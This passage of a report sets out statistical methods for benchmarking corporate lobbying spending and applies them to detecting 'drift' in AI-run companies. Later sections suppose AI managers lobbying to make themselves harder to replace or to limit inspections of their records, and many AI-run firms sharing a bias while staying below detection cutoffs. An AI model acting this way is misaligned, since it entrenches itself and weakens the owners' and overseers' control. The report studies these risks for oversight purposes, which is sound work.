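Most companies report no lobbying, so the benchmark needs two equations. The first estimates p, the chance that a company lobbies in a given year:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(sales) + industry + year

The second uses only the companies that lobby:

ln(spending) = c + d × ln(sales) + industry + year

The "industry" and "year" terms adjust for differences between industries and between years. Separate equations allow company size to matter more for whether a company lobbies than for how much it spends, as Kerr and colleagues found. Because the model uses the logarithm of spending, spending double the predicted amount and spending half of it count as equally large deviations.

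The two results can then be combined:

chance of spending at least x = p × (share of similar lobbying companies that spend at least x)

If 2% of similar companies lobby, and 30% of those spend $200,000 or more, then 0.6% of similar companies spend that much. Spending $200,000 would be ordinary for a company that lobbies, but it is unusual for a company of this kind to lobby at all.

Lobbying data contain too many zeros to use a single equation and add $1 to everyone's spending, even though zero has no logarithm. *Methods and Concepts in Economic Complexity* (2018), which uses gaps from a prediction to separate "more than expected" from "less than expected", adds 1, but only because its typical values are far larger than 1. In Lincoln's sample, about three-quarters of the companies spent nothing in a typical year. If the rest follow a lognormal distribution, adding 1 to spending measured in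 dollars would put a cutoff three standard deviations above the average at about $350 million. Adding 1 to the same spending measured in thousands of dollars would put the cutoff at about $13 million.

A zero can also hide spending below the reporting threshold, as Conway and colleagues note.

### Adding the company's history and the calendar

The second prediction adds the company's own record and the decisions it faces:

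ln(spending) = c + d × ln(sales) + h × ln(last year's spending) + pending decisions + industry + year

If h is close to 1, the prediction is mostly last year's figure. A company that did not lobby last year needs a separate prediction based on other companies new to lobbying.

The simplest measure of pending decisions is the number of bills, rules and expiring laws that directly affect the company. A better one would give more weight to those that usually attract lobbying. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) used logistic regression, random forests and neural networks to predict which US bills companies and other groups would lobby on. Before looking at the company's reports, an observer could use such predictions to estimate how much lobbying to expect.

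Disclosure reports may not show whether peers lobbied on the same decision. Cunningham (2025), in *Lobbying Report Compliance*, found that only 68.4% of corporate tax lobbying reports, on average, fully met the disclosure rules. Some peers that seem to have ignored a tax bill may have lobbied on it but described their work badly.

The observer should keep both predictions. The one made without the company's history helps show whether it spends a lot for a company of its kind, and the one made with that history helps show whether it spends a lot by its own standards.

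### Measuring the gap

The score for each company is

score = (ln(actual spending) − ln(predicted spending)) ÷ spread

The spread is the typical gap between companies' actual and predicted values. Finance researchers use similar gaps. *Industry Characteristics and Financial Risk Spillovers* (2022), for example, predicts the logarithm of companies' investment from their size, debt and other traits, then studies the difference between actual and predicted investment.

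The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, works badly when the data contain extreme values. Suppose nine similar companies spend 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 50 times their predicted amounts. The last company is obviously unusual, but it raises the average and the standard deviation so much that it is only 2.7 standard deviations above the average. In a group of ten or fewer, no company can be three standard deviations from an average that includes it, however much it spends. Kang's groups of leading energy companies and associations had only 8 to 12 members.

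A safer measure is the median absolute deviation. The observer finds the median of the logarithms, then each company's distance from it, and then the median of those distances. Multiplying by 1.48 makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the logarithms form a bell curve. For the nine companies, this gives a spread of 0.39. The company that spends 50 times its prediction now has a score of 10, and a cutoff of three spreads would be about 3.2 times the prediction.

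Weston and colleagues describe how extreme members of a peer group can hide other unusual accounts by making the group look more varied, or make ordinary accounts look unusual by pulling the group's center away from them. To reduce these effects, the researchers compare each member with its own peer group and keep only the 75% that match theirs most closely. An observer could do the same with companies, though dropping a quarter of an already small group leaves very few.

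### A worked cutoff

We can use the median and mean that Lincoln reports for long-lived public companies that lobbied, $397,290 and $1,915,630 a year. The mean is 4.8 times the median. In a lognormal distribution, with s as the standard deviation of the logarithms,

mean ÷ median = e^(s² ÷ 2)

so

s = √(2 × ln 4.82) ≈ 1.77

With no information about a company except that it lobbies, the best prediction is the median. A three-spread cutoff is then

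$397,290 × e^(3 × 1.77) ≈ $81 million a year

or about 200 times the median. General Electric, the biggest spender, averaged only $32 million. A benchmark this loose would almost never flag anyone.

Lowering the cutoff to two spreads, or about $14 million, doesn't help much. It would flag roughly the ten biggest spenders, most of which have lobbied heavily for years.

Better predictions help more. If size, industry and other traits explain a share R² of the variation in the logarithms, the remaining spread is 1.77 × √(1 − R²). The last column below is for a company with predicted spending of $397,290.

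| Variation explained | Remaining spread | Three-spread cutoff | Cutoff in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 205 times the prediction | $81 million |
| 8% | 1.70 | 165 times | $65 million |
| 50% | 1.25 | 43 times | $17 million |
| 75% | 0.89 | 14 times | $5.7 million |

The 75% in the last row comes from Lincoln's regressions, but it is too optimistic for a comparison with peers. Those regressions include each company's own average spending, so the figure partly measures how closely companies stick to their usual level. They also predict spending in dollars rather than its logarithm, which gives much more weight to big spenders such as General Electric. Lincoln does not report how well size, industry and year predict the logarithm of spending without the company averages.

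The 8% in the second row is what sales alone explained in Kerr and colleagues' data, also in dollars. A good set of peers should explain more, so a realistic cutoff is probably between 14 and 165 times the prediction. Even at 14 times, a company predicted to spend about $400,000 could spend $5 million without being flagged.

The spread also varies by industry. Lincoln found that the mean was 2.2 times the median in services but 6.2 times in manufacturing. By the same calculation, the starting cutoff would be about 43 times the median in services and 310 times in manufacturing. An observer who used one spread for every industry would flag too few service companies and too many manufacturers.

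### How many companies to flag

Statistics cannot determine the right cutoff. Under the lognormal assumption, about one in 740 companies exceeds three spreads by chance each year. With roughly 400 companies lobbying, a cutoff of three spreads would produce about one chance flag every two years, while a cutoff of two would produce about nine a year.

Bolton and Hand suggest setting the number of cases to flag by how many investigators can examine, then trying to catch as many real problems as possible within that limit. *Bipartite structure and dynamics of political corruption networks* (2026) does something similar with Spanish and Brazilian corruption cases. It scores how unusual each participant is and marks about 0.5% of them as outliers. The researchers chose that percentage, so it doesn't measure how many participants really were unusual. They also show every participant's score, so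 readers can apply a different cutoff.

A known cutoff gives companies a reason to stay just below it. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, money launderers began splitting large sums into smaller deposits, as Bolton and Hand describe. A company could similarly split its lobbying among subsidiaries, so an observer should add up the lobbying of the parent company and all its subsidiaries before calculating a score.

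### Quantile regression

Quantile regression avoids the assumption that spending is lognormal. It directly estimates the amount that, say, 95% of similar companies stay below, instead of predicting typical spending and adding three spreads. It does this by penalizing errors unequally. For the 95% line, each unit a company is above the line counts 19 times as much as each unit a company is below it. The line with the smallest total penalty has about 95% of the companies below it.

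The gap between the 50% and 95% lines can also widen or narrow with company size, which is useful if, for example, large companies differ more from each other than small ones do.

The observer has to say which companies a percentage such as "the top 5%" refers to. If spending is lognormal with Lincoln's figures, the top 5% of companies that lobby spend more than about $7.4 million a year, while the top 5% of all companies, including those that don't lobby, spend more than about $1.6 million.

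The method is weak for extreme cutoffs and small groups, where an observer would most want to use it. With 400 companies, only about four are above the 99th percentile, so one or two unusual companies can move that cutoff a lot. With a dozen companies, the method cannot estimate the 99th percentile at all. It is most useful for moderate cutoffs in a large sample.

### Matched peers

An even simpler method is to find the most similar companies and count how many spend at least as much. The company's position is

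(1 + number of peers that spend at least as much) ÷ (1 + number of peers)

If none of 20 peers spends as much as the organization, the result is 1 in 21, or about 5%, and it would be no lower if the organization spent even more.

Matching is common in research on lobbying. In *The corporate value of (corrupt) lobbying*, Borisov, Goldman and Gupta (2014) studied how the shares of S&P 500 companies reacted in January 2006, when the lobbyist Jack Abramoff pleaded guilty to bribing officials. Each extra $100,000 a company had spent on lobbying over the previous three years was associated with a loss of about $1.2 million in market value. To check that other differences between companies did not explain this result, Borisov and colleagues matched companies that lobbied with similar ones that did not. They also compared similar companies with different levels of lobbying, using a generalized propensity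 score, which estimates how likely a company with given traits is to spend a given amount.

They needed the score to make a fair comparison, but a benchmark could use it directly. Spending that is very unlikely given a company's traits is the departure from normal that an observer is looking for.

Some evidence suggests that comparing a company with its close neighbors works better than comparing it with every other company. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) tested 17 detection methods, and a combination of them, on company financial statements. A method that compares each company with its nearest neighbors was the most accurate in four of the five years studied. A related method produced the best of the 90 results: 12 of the 20 companies it ranked as most suspicious had statements marked as containing misinformation. An observer should expect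 lower accuracy in practice, because this was the best result of many.

Weston and colleagues also found that peer groups could catch credit card fraud that did not stand out from the whole population. A peer comparison could likewise find a small company that lobbies far more than similar businesses but far less than General Electric. The comparison is also easy to explain, because anyone can look at the list of peers and object to a bad match.

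### Published measures of abnormal lobbying

In accounting research, "abnormal" often means the part of a figure that a model does not predict. Lobbying research does not seem to have a standard measure of this kind. *Corporate Lobbying and Firm Performance*, for instance, ranks companies by lobbying intensity, which is a problem because spending does not rise in proportion to sales.

The closest published example is *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008), which combined lobbying records with 205 large frauds detected between 1998 and 2004. Among companies that lobbied, those committing a fraud that had not yet been detected spent an average of $3.48 million a year, 77% more than the $1.97 million spent by the others. Adjusting for company size, market value relative to book value, industry and year reduced the gap from $1.51 million to $457,000.

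Yu and Yu then compared 57 fraudulent companies with their own records. These companies spent $2.08 million a year on lobbying during their frauds, 29% more than the $1.61 million they spent at other times. After adjustments for the year and each company's usual level, the gap was $455,000, almost the same as in the comparison with peers. This agreement makes it less likely that the fraudulent companies had simply always lobbied heavily. The results don't show that they lobbied to hide the fraud, because a company in trouble may have many other reasons to seek the government's help.

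The results would still be nearly useless for finding individual frauds, because two groups can show a statistically clear difference even when almost every member of both looks ordinary. The median company in the study's lobbying sample spent $1.17 million a year and the mean was $2.03 million, which implies a spread of about 1.05 on a natural-log scale. A cutoff three spreads above the median would be about $27 million, nearly eight times what the average fraudulent company spent.

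### When a company's history and its peers disagree

A fast-growing AI company's lobbying can look unusual compared with its own history even when it looks ordinary compared with its peers'. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose by more than 330% in 2025, to $3.1 million. Suppose the typical spread of yearly changes in log spending is 0.3, which corresponds to a 35% increase. A three-spread rule would then flag any company whose spending rose to more than 2.5 times the previous year's level. Anthropic's rose to at least 4.3 times, a change of about 4.9 spreads.

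But Anthropic's spending was modest compared with that of the eight large technology companies that Issue One examined, which averaged $8.9 million each in 2025, almost three times as much.

The observer can also compare the growth in the company's spending with that of its peers. OpenAI's spending rose nearly 70% in 2025, though one competitor is too few to establish what was normal for an AI developer. If that increase was normal, Anthropic spent about 2.5 times as much as expected, and its score falls to 3.1, barely above the cutoff. The score would fall below the cutoff if the spread were 0.35 instead of 0.3.

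Choosing the spread for this rule takes care. Yu and Yu write that lobbying expenses usually changed by less than 10% a year, but they seem to mean the average across companies. Spending by individual companies often changes more, as it did at many of the TrumpRx drug companies in 2025.

A company can also pass a comparison with its own history but fail one with its peers. General Electric spent heavily for years, so its usual spending would pass the first comparison even if it was far above its peers'. Spending can also reach a high level slowly. If a company multiplied its spending by 2.4 every year, it could go from $100,000 to about $8 million in five years without breaking the 2.5-times rule, and only the comparison with peers could catch it.

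When the two rules disagree, averaging the scores would lose useful information. A high score against the company's own history is a reason to ask what changed that year, and a high score against its peers is a reason to ask what this company has at stake that the others don't.

### A new company with no true peers

A new AI-run company would have no lobbying history, and there may be no other AI-run company like it. The most useful test at first is whether it lobbies at all, because companies rarely start lobbying.

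If the company starts lobbying, the best available peers are human-run companies in their first years of lobbying, with similar sales, customers and regulators. Companies that have lobbied for years would make a poor comparison because newcomers usually start small. Kerr and colleagues found median first-year spending of roughly $140,000 in 2023 dollars, but that figure is for public companies, and a small private business would probably start lower.

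Some newcomers already have experience. Bolton and Hand point out that people with their first credit card tend to use it cautiously, while those who transfer a loan from another card do not. An AI-run company whose owner already has a Washington office might lobby like an experienced company from the start, so its peers should be new subsidiaries of companies that already lobby.

Sometimes it will be unclear which group a company belongs to. Hollmén, in *User profiling and classification for fraud detection in mobile communications networks*, first identified groups of phone users from their call data and then assigned each user to a group. An observer could use several groups at once and weight them by how well each one fits. Suppose a company seems 60% like a software start-up and 40% like a government contractor. If 2% of the start-ups and 30% of the contractors spend as much as it does,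 then

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% ≈ 13%

so its spending is not very unusual. If it were clearly a software start-up, the figure would be 2%. The observer should report both, because the answer depends mostly on the choice of group.

Some companies will have no suitable peer group. Weston and colleagues warn that peer comparison does not work for every account, and they measure a peer group's quality by how closely its members followed the account in the past. A new company has no history to test this on, so for the first year or two an observer may find no reliable baseline, and should record that rather than "normal".

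As AI-run companies become more common, they could serve as each other's peers. That would make the comparisons closer, but if these companies all lobbied more, the baseline could rise too. Bolton and Hand mention a proposal to leave out very suspicious scores when updating a baseline, but a gradual rise across all the companies might not produce any such scores. The observer should also keep an older baseline built only from human-run companies, adjust it for inflation, and compare every new company with both baselines.

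## What a flag can and cannot show

An AI-run organization has "drifted" if its AI systems pursue political aims that its owners and directors did not choose. If few organizations have drifted, most of those that a benchmark flags will not have, even if the benchmark is quite accurate. Nobody has measured how often drift happens, so the rates below are only illustrative.

### How many flags would be false alarms

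Suppose 10 of 10,000 organizations have drifted, and a test catches half of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 5 organizations that have drifted and about 100 that have not, so fewer than 5% of its flags are correct. It also misses the other 5 that have drifted.

An observer could then give the 105 a second, independent check. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest, an average of 4.5 real cases and 5 false ones remain, so about 47% are real. For any single test,

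share of flags that are real = (d × c) ÷ (d × c + (1 − d) × f)

where d is the share of organizations that have drifted, c is the share of those that the test catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The table keeps both tests the same and changes only the assumed rate of drift.

| Organizations that have drifted | Flags that are real | Real cases after the second check |
|---|---|---|
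| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 5% | 47% |
| 100 in 10,000 | 34% | 90% |
| 1,000 in 10,000 | 85% | 99% |

A flag could therefore be almost worthless or fairly strong evidence, depending on how common drift is, which nobody knows. An observer could narrow the range by closely examining a random sample of AI-run organizations, flagged or not. Finding no drift in 300 of them would make a rate of 1% or more unlikely, but it would not show whether the rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

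The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A start-up that sells to the government, like Coretsu, might look unusual in both its total spending and its spending relative to sales, for the same innocent reason. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the false flags instead of 5%, only 8% of the remaining cases would be real.

Expecting to catch half of the drifted organizations is also optimistic. Yu and Yu found that fraudulent companies spent 77% more on lobbying than others, which offers a rough comparison, although fraud is not the same as drift. If spending in both groups is lognormal with the same spread, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest companies would catch only about 4% of the fraudulent ones. If drifted organizations were as hard to detect and made up 10 in every 10,000, fewer than 1 in 200 flags would be correct.

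### The same problem in other kinds of screening

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg 2002) describes a hypothetical agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. On a sensitive setting, a lie detector would catch eight of the spies, but about 1,600 people would fail the test. On a less sensitive setting, only about 40 innocent people would fail, but eight spies would pass. A committee of scientists chaired by Fienberg found both results unacceptable and warned that too much faith in the test could lead agencies to neglect other security measures.

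Models used to detect accounting fraud have a similar problem. In an example from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, newer models catch 42 of 60 frauds among 10,000 companies but also flag 3,976 companies with no known fraud, so only about 1% of the flagged companies are known frauds.

Some of those 3,976 companies may not be innocent. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The estimate comes from comparing other companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under intense scrutiny after the auditor collapsed in the wake of the Enron scandal. If the 60 known frauds were a third of the total, and the models caught the hidden ones equally well, about 3% of the flags would be correct. An investigation that finds nothing therefore does not prove a company innocent,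 but nearly all the flags would be false even if undiscovered frauds were counted.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. The same is true in the example of 10 drifted organizations in 10,000. A test that caught all ten would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 9%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 33%, even if the test still missed half of the drifted organizations.

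*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* suggests waiting for a time before acting on a signal, because responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. Waiting would help less with lobbying, because companies that lobby tend to keep doing so, and a company with an innocent reason for high spending this quarter will probably have the same reason next quarter.

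### Harm within the normal range

An organization that passes the test resembles its peers, but its peers may be doing harm. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 41% of large American public companies misrepresent their financial reports in an average year, not counting simple clerical errors. A benchmark built from those reports would treat a lot of misreporting as normal. A lobbying benchmark has the same weakness, because it measures what companies do, not whether the public benefits.

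A spending test might have caught little of Enron's political activity. Yu and Yu report that the company spent more than $5 million on lobbyists between 1997 and its collapse. That is roughly $1 million a year, slightly less than the median company in their lobbying sample. Yet Enron won favorable treatment from federal and state governments 49 times, according to a count they cite, and it helped block regulation of its energy derivatives trading.

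Lobbying may also make misconduct harder to find. Among the frauds that Yu and Yu studied, those at companies that lobbied lasted an average of 711 days before anyone detected them, compared with 594 days at other companies. The gap grew to about 300 days after adjusting for size and industry. Regulators were the first to find 12% of the frauds at companies that lobbied and 19% of the others. However, the study covers only detected frauds, and other differences between the companies could explain the results.

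Watching only the most extreme cases can leave a lot of harm in place. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which regulators do best by concentrating on the most fraudulent companies. This brings companies' levels of fraud closer together but does not eliminate fraud. If overseers of AI-run organizations looked only at the biggest outliers, political activity might similarly settle at a level where no organization stood out.

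Many ordinary budgets can also add up to a lot of influence, which is the main worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Suppose AI systems from one developer ran 200 companies, each spending about $400,000 a year on lobbying, roughly the median in Lincoln's study. The companies would spend $80 million in total, more than the $71 million that eight large technology companies spent in 2025. If the systems shared a bias, all 200 companies might push policy in the same direction without any exceeding the benchmark. An observer should therefore also add up lobbying by organizations that rely on the same AI system.

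### When the peer group changes

A benchmark recalculated every year can stop working quite early in a shift to AI-run companies. Suppose the human-run companies in a group typically spend about $400,000 on lobbying, and the cutoff is $5.7 million, 14 times as much. AI-run companies then join the group and typically spend about $8 million, 20 times as much as the human-run ones, with the same spread. At first, the typical AI-run company is well above the cutoff.

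The new companies raise the group's median a little and its spread much more. The next table shows the three-spread cutoff recalculated using the median absolute deviation.

| AI-run share of the peer group | Cutoff | Does the typical AI-run company exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.7 million | Yes |
| 10% | about $9.6 million | No |
| 20% | about $20 million | No |

When only a tenth of the group is AI-run, the typical AI-run company is no longer flagged, even though its spending has not changed. Measures based on medians work well when a few companies are unusual, but not when a whole new kind of company enters the group.

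Keeping a baseline of dated records from human-run companies avoids this problem. Records up to 2026 should work, because no AI-run business is known to have lobbied yet. But many human-run companies already use AI to draft documents, so records from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 might be better for measuring comments or letters.

A baseline will also become outdated for innocent reasons. Human-run companies lobbied much more on trade in 2025 because of new tariffs, and a 2024 baseline would have made many of them look unusual. If most companies look normal against the current baseline but unusual against the old one, lobbying has changed across the group, and the observer should look for a group-wide cause before investigating individual companies.

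### What to check after a flag

The first question is who authorized the activity. US lobbying reports are signed. For example, a manager of federal government relations signed General Electric's report for the first half of 2004. But a signature does not show who chose the lobbying goals. For an AI-run company, better evidence would be an instruction or budget that the owner approved before the lobbying began. Under Delaware's draft bill, the state could look for this in the AI manager's record of its actions.

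Approval can be a formality if an owner accepts hundreds of AI recommendations a month without reading them. A missing approval doesn't prove that the activity was unauthorized, since owners often give managers general authority to protect the business.

An observer can then compare the lobbying with the owner's stated aims, preferably ones written down before the flag was raised. A delivery company that asks for cheaper permits is pursuing ordinary self-interest. If its AI manager lobbied for a rule that made AI managers harder to replace, it would be hard to see what the owner gained. Human managers can also lobby for their own benefit, so a mismatch is a sign that the owner has poor control over the manager, but not that the problem is unique to AI.

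The share of lobbying aimed at the body that oversees the organization also matters. An observer can count how often the overseer appears in the organization's US lobbying reports. Lobbying an overseer is common. Yu and Yu cite a count of about 300 companies and other organizations that tried to influence investigations by the GAO, Congress's audit office, over six years. The organization's specific requests are more revealing. A request for lower fees would be routine, while a request to limit inspections of the AI manager's records would deserve more attention, even though it could also save the organization money.

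Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, but they are more convincing together. If lobbying had no prior approval, brought the owner no obvious benefit and aimed to weaken oversight, ordinary self-interest would be a poor explanation. In the earlier example, a third check as accurate as the second would raise the share of flagged cases that are real from 47% to 94%. This assumes the checks are independent, which they would not be if they all relied on records the AI manager wrote. Interviews with the owner and officials' own calendars would help because the AI manager did not produce them.

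### The cost of a wrong accusation

There are about 20 false flags for each real one, so opening an inquiry into every flagged organization is worthwhile only if finding one case of drift justifies troubling about 20 innocent organizations. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the inquiry is a short, private request for an explanation, but not if it is a public accusation.

Beneish and Vorst (*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, 2021) found that the cost of a fraud model's errors depends on who uses it. Even the best of the seven models they tested produced more than 100 false alarms for each real case, which made all seven too expensive for auditors. Several were still worthwhile for regulators, who can investigate only a limited number of companies. Companies that regulators wrongly suspected also lost relatively little market value.

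A public label can cost far more. In early 2026, the Trump administration named the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, but the court blocked them within a month, so nobody can check the estimate. The case is an imperfect comparison because people run Anthropic and the dispute was not about its lobbying.

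The court also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding. A memo claimed that Anthropic could disable or change its AI during military operations, but the company had no such access. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only through the lawsuit and could readily have corrected it had it known earlier. Giving a flagged organization notice and a chance to reply is fair and is an easy way to remove false alarms.

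### Legal protection for lobbying

Annenberg Classroom's *Right to Petition the Government* explains that in the United States, the First Amendment protects letter-writing campaigns as well as lobbying. The protection covers even selfish requests. Companies that agree to fix prices break antitrust law, but under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine they can lobby for a law that fixes prices, according to the Free Speech Center. The doctrine does not protect a "sham", such as a proceeding meant only to harass a competitor. Patel (2024), in *Free Markets and Free Speech*, notes that courts disagree about how to apply this exception, so an overseer could not safely assume that a flagged campaign falls within it.

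Courts also limit what the government can do in response to advocacy. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the test for unlawful retaliation. The company must have engaged in protected speech, the government must have taken serious action against it, and the speech must have caused the action. The California court and a federal appeals court in Washington, which reviewed a parallel designation under a different law, both found that Anthropic met the first two conditions, but they disagreed about the cause. The California judge found that the administration was punishing public criticism, while the majority in Washington attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in November, according to the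 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

If an agency penalized an organization because of a lobbying flag, the cause would be much easier to prove, since the agency's own files would show that protected activity prompted the penalty. The penalty would be easier to defend if it were for a separate violation, such as a false lobbying report, that the agency would have punished anyway. Neither court had to consider whether a company run by AI has the same rights as other companies.

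Even a government request for information can raise legal problems. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centers that had received a state subpoena for its donors' names. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the subpoena alone harmed the group's freedom of association enough for it to sue, before any court had enforced the demand. An agency that demanded the names of everyone funding a flagged campaign could face a similar challenge. A request for records that a company had agreed to keep, as in Delaware's proposed program, would probably be easier to defend, especially if the state asked every company in the program for the same ones.
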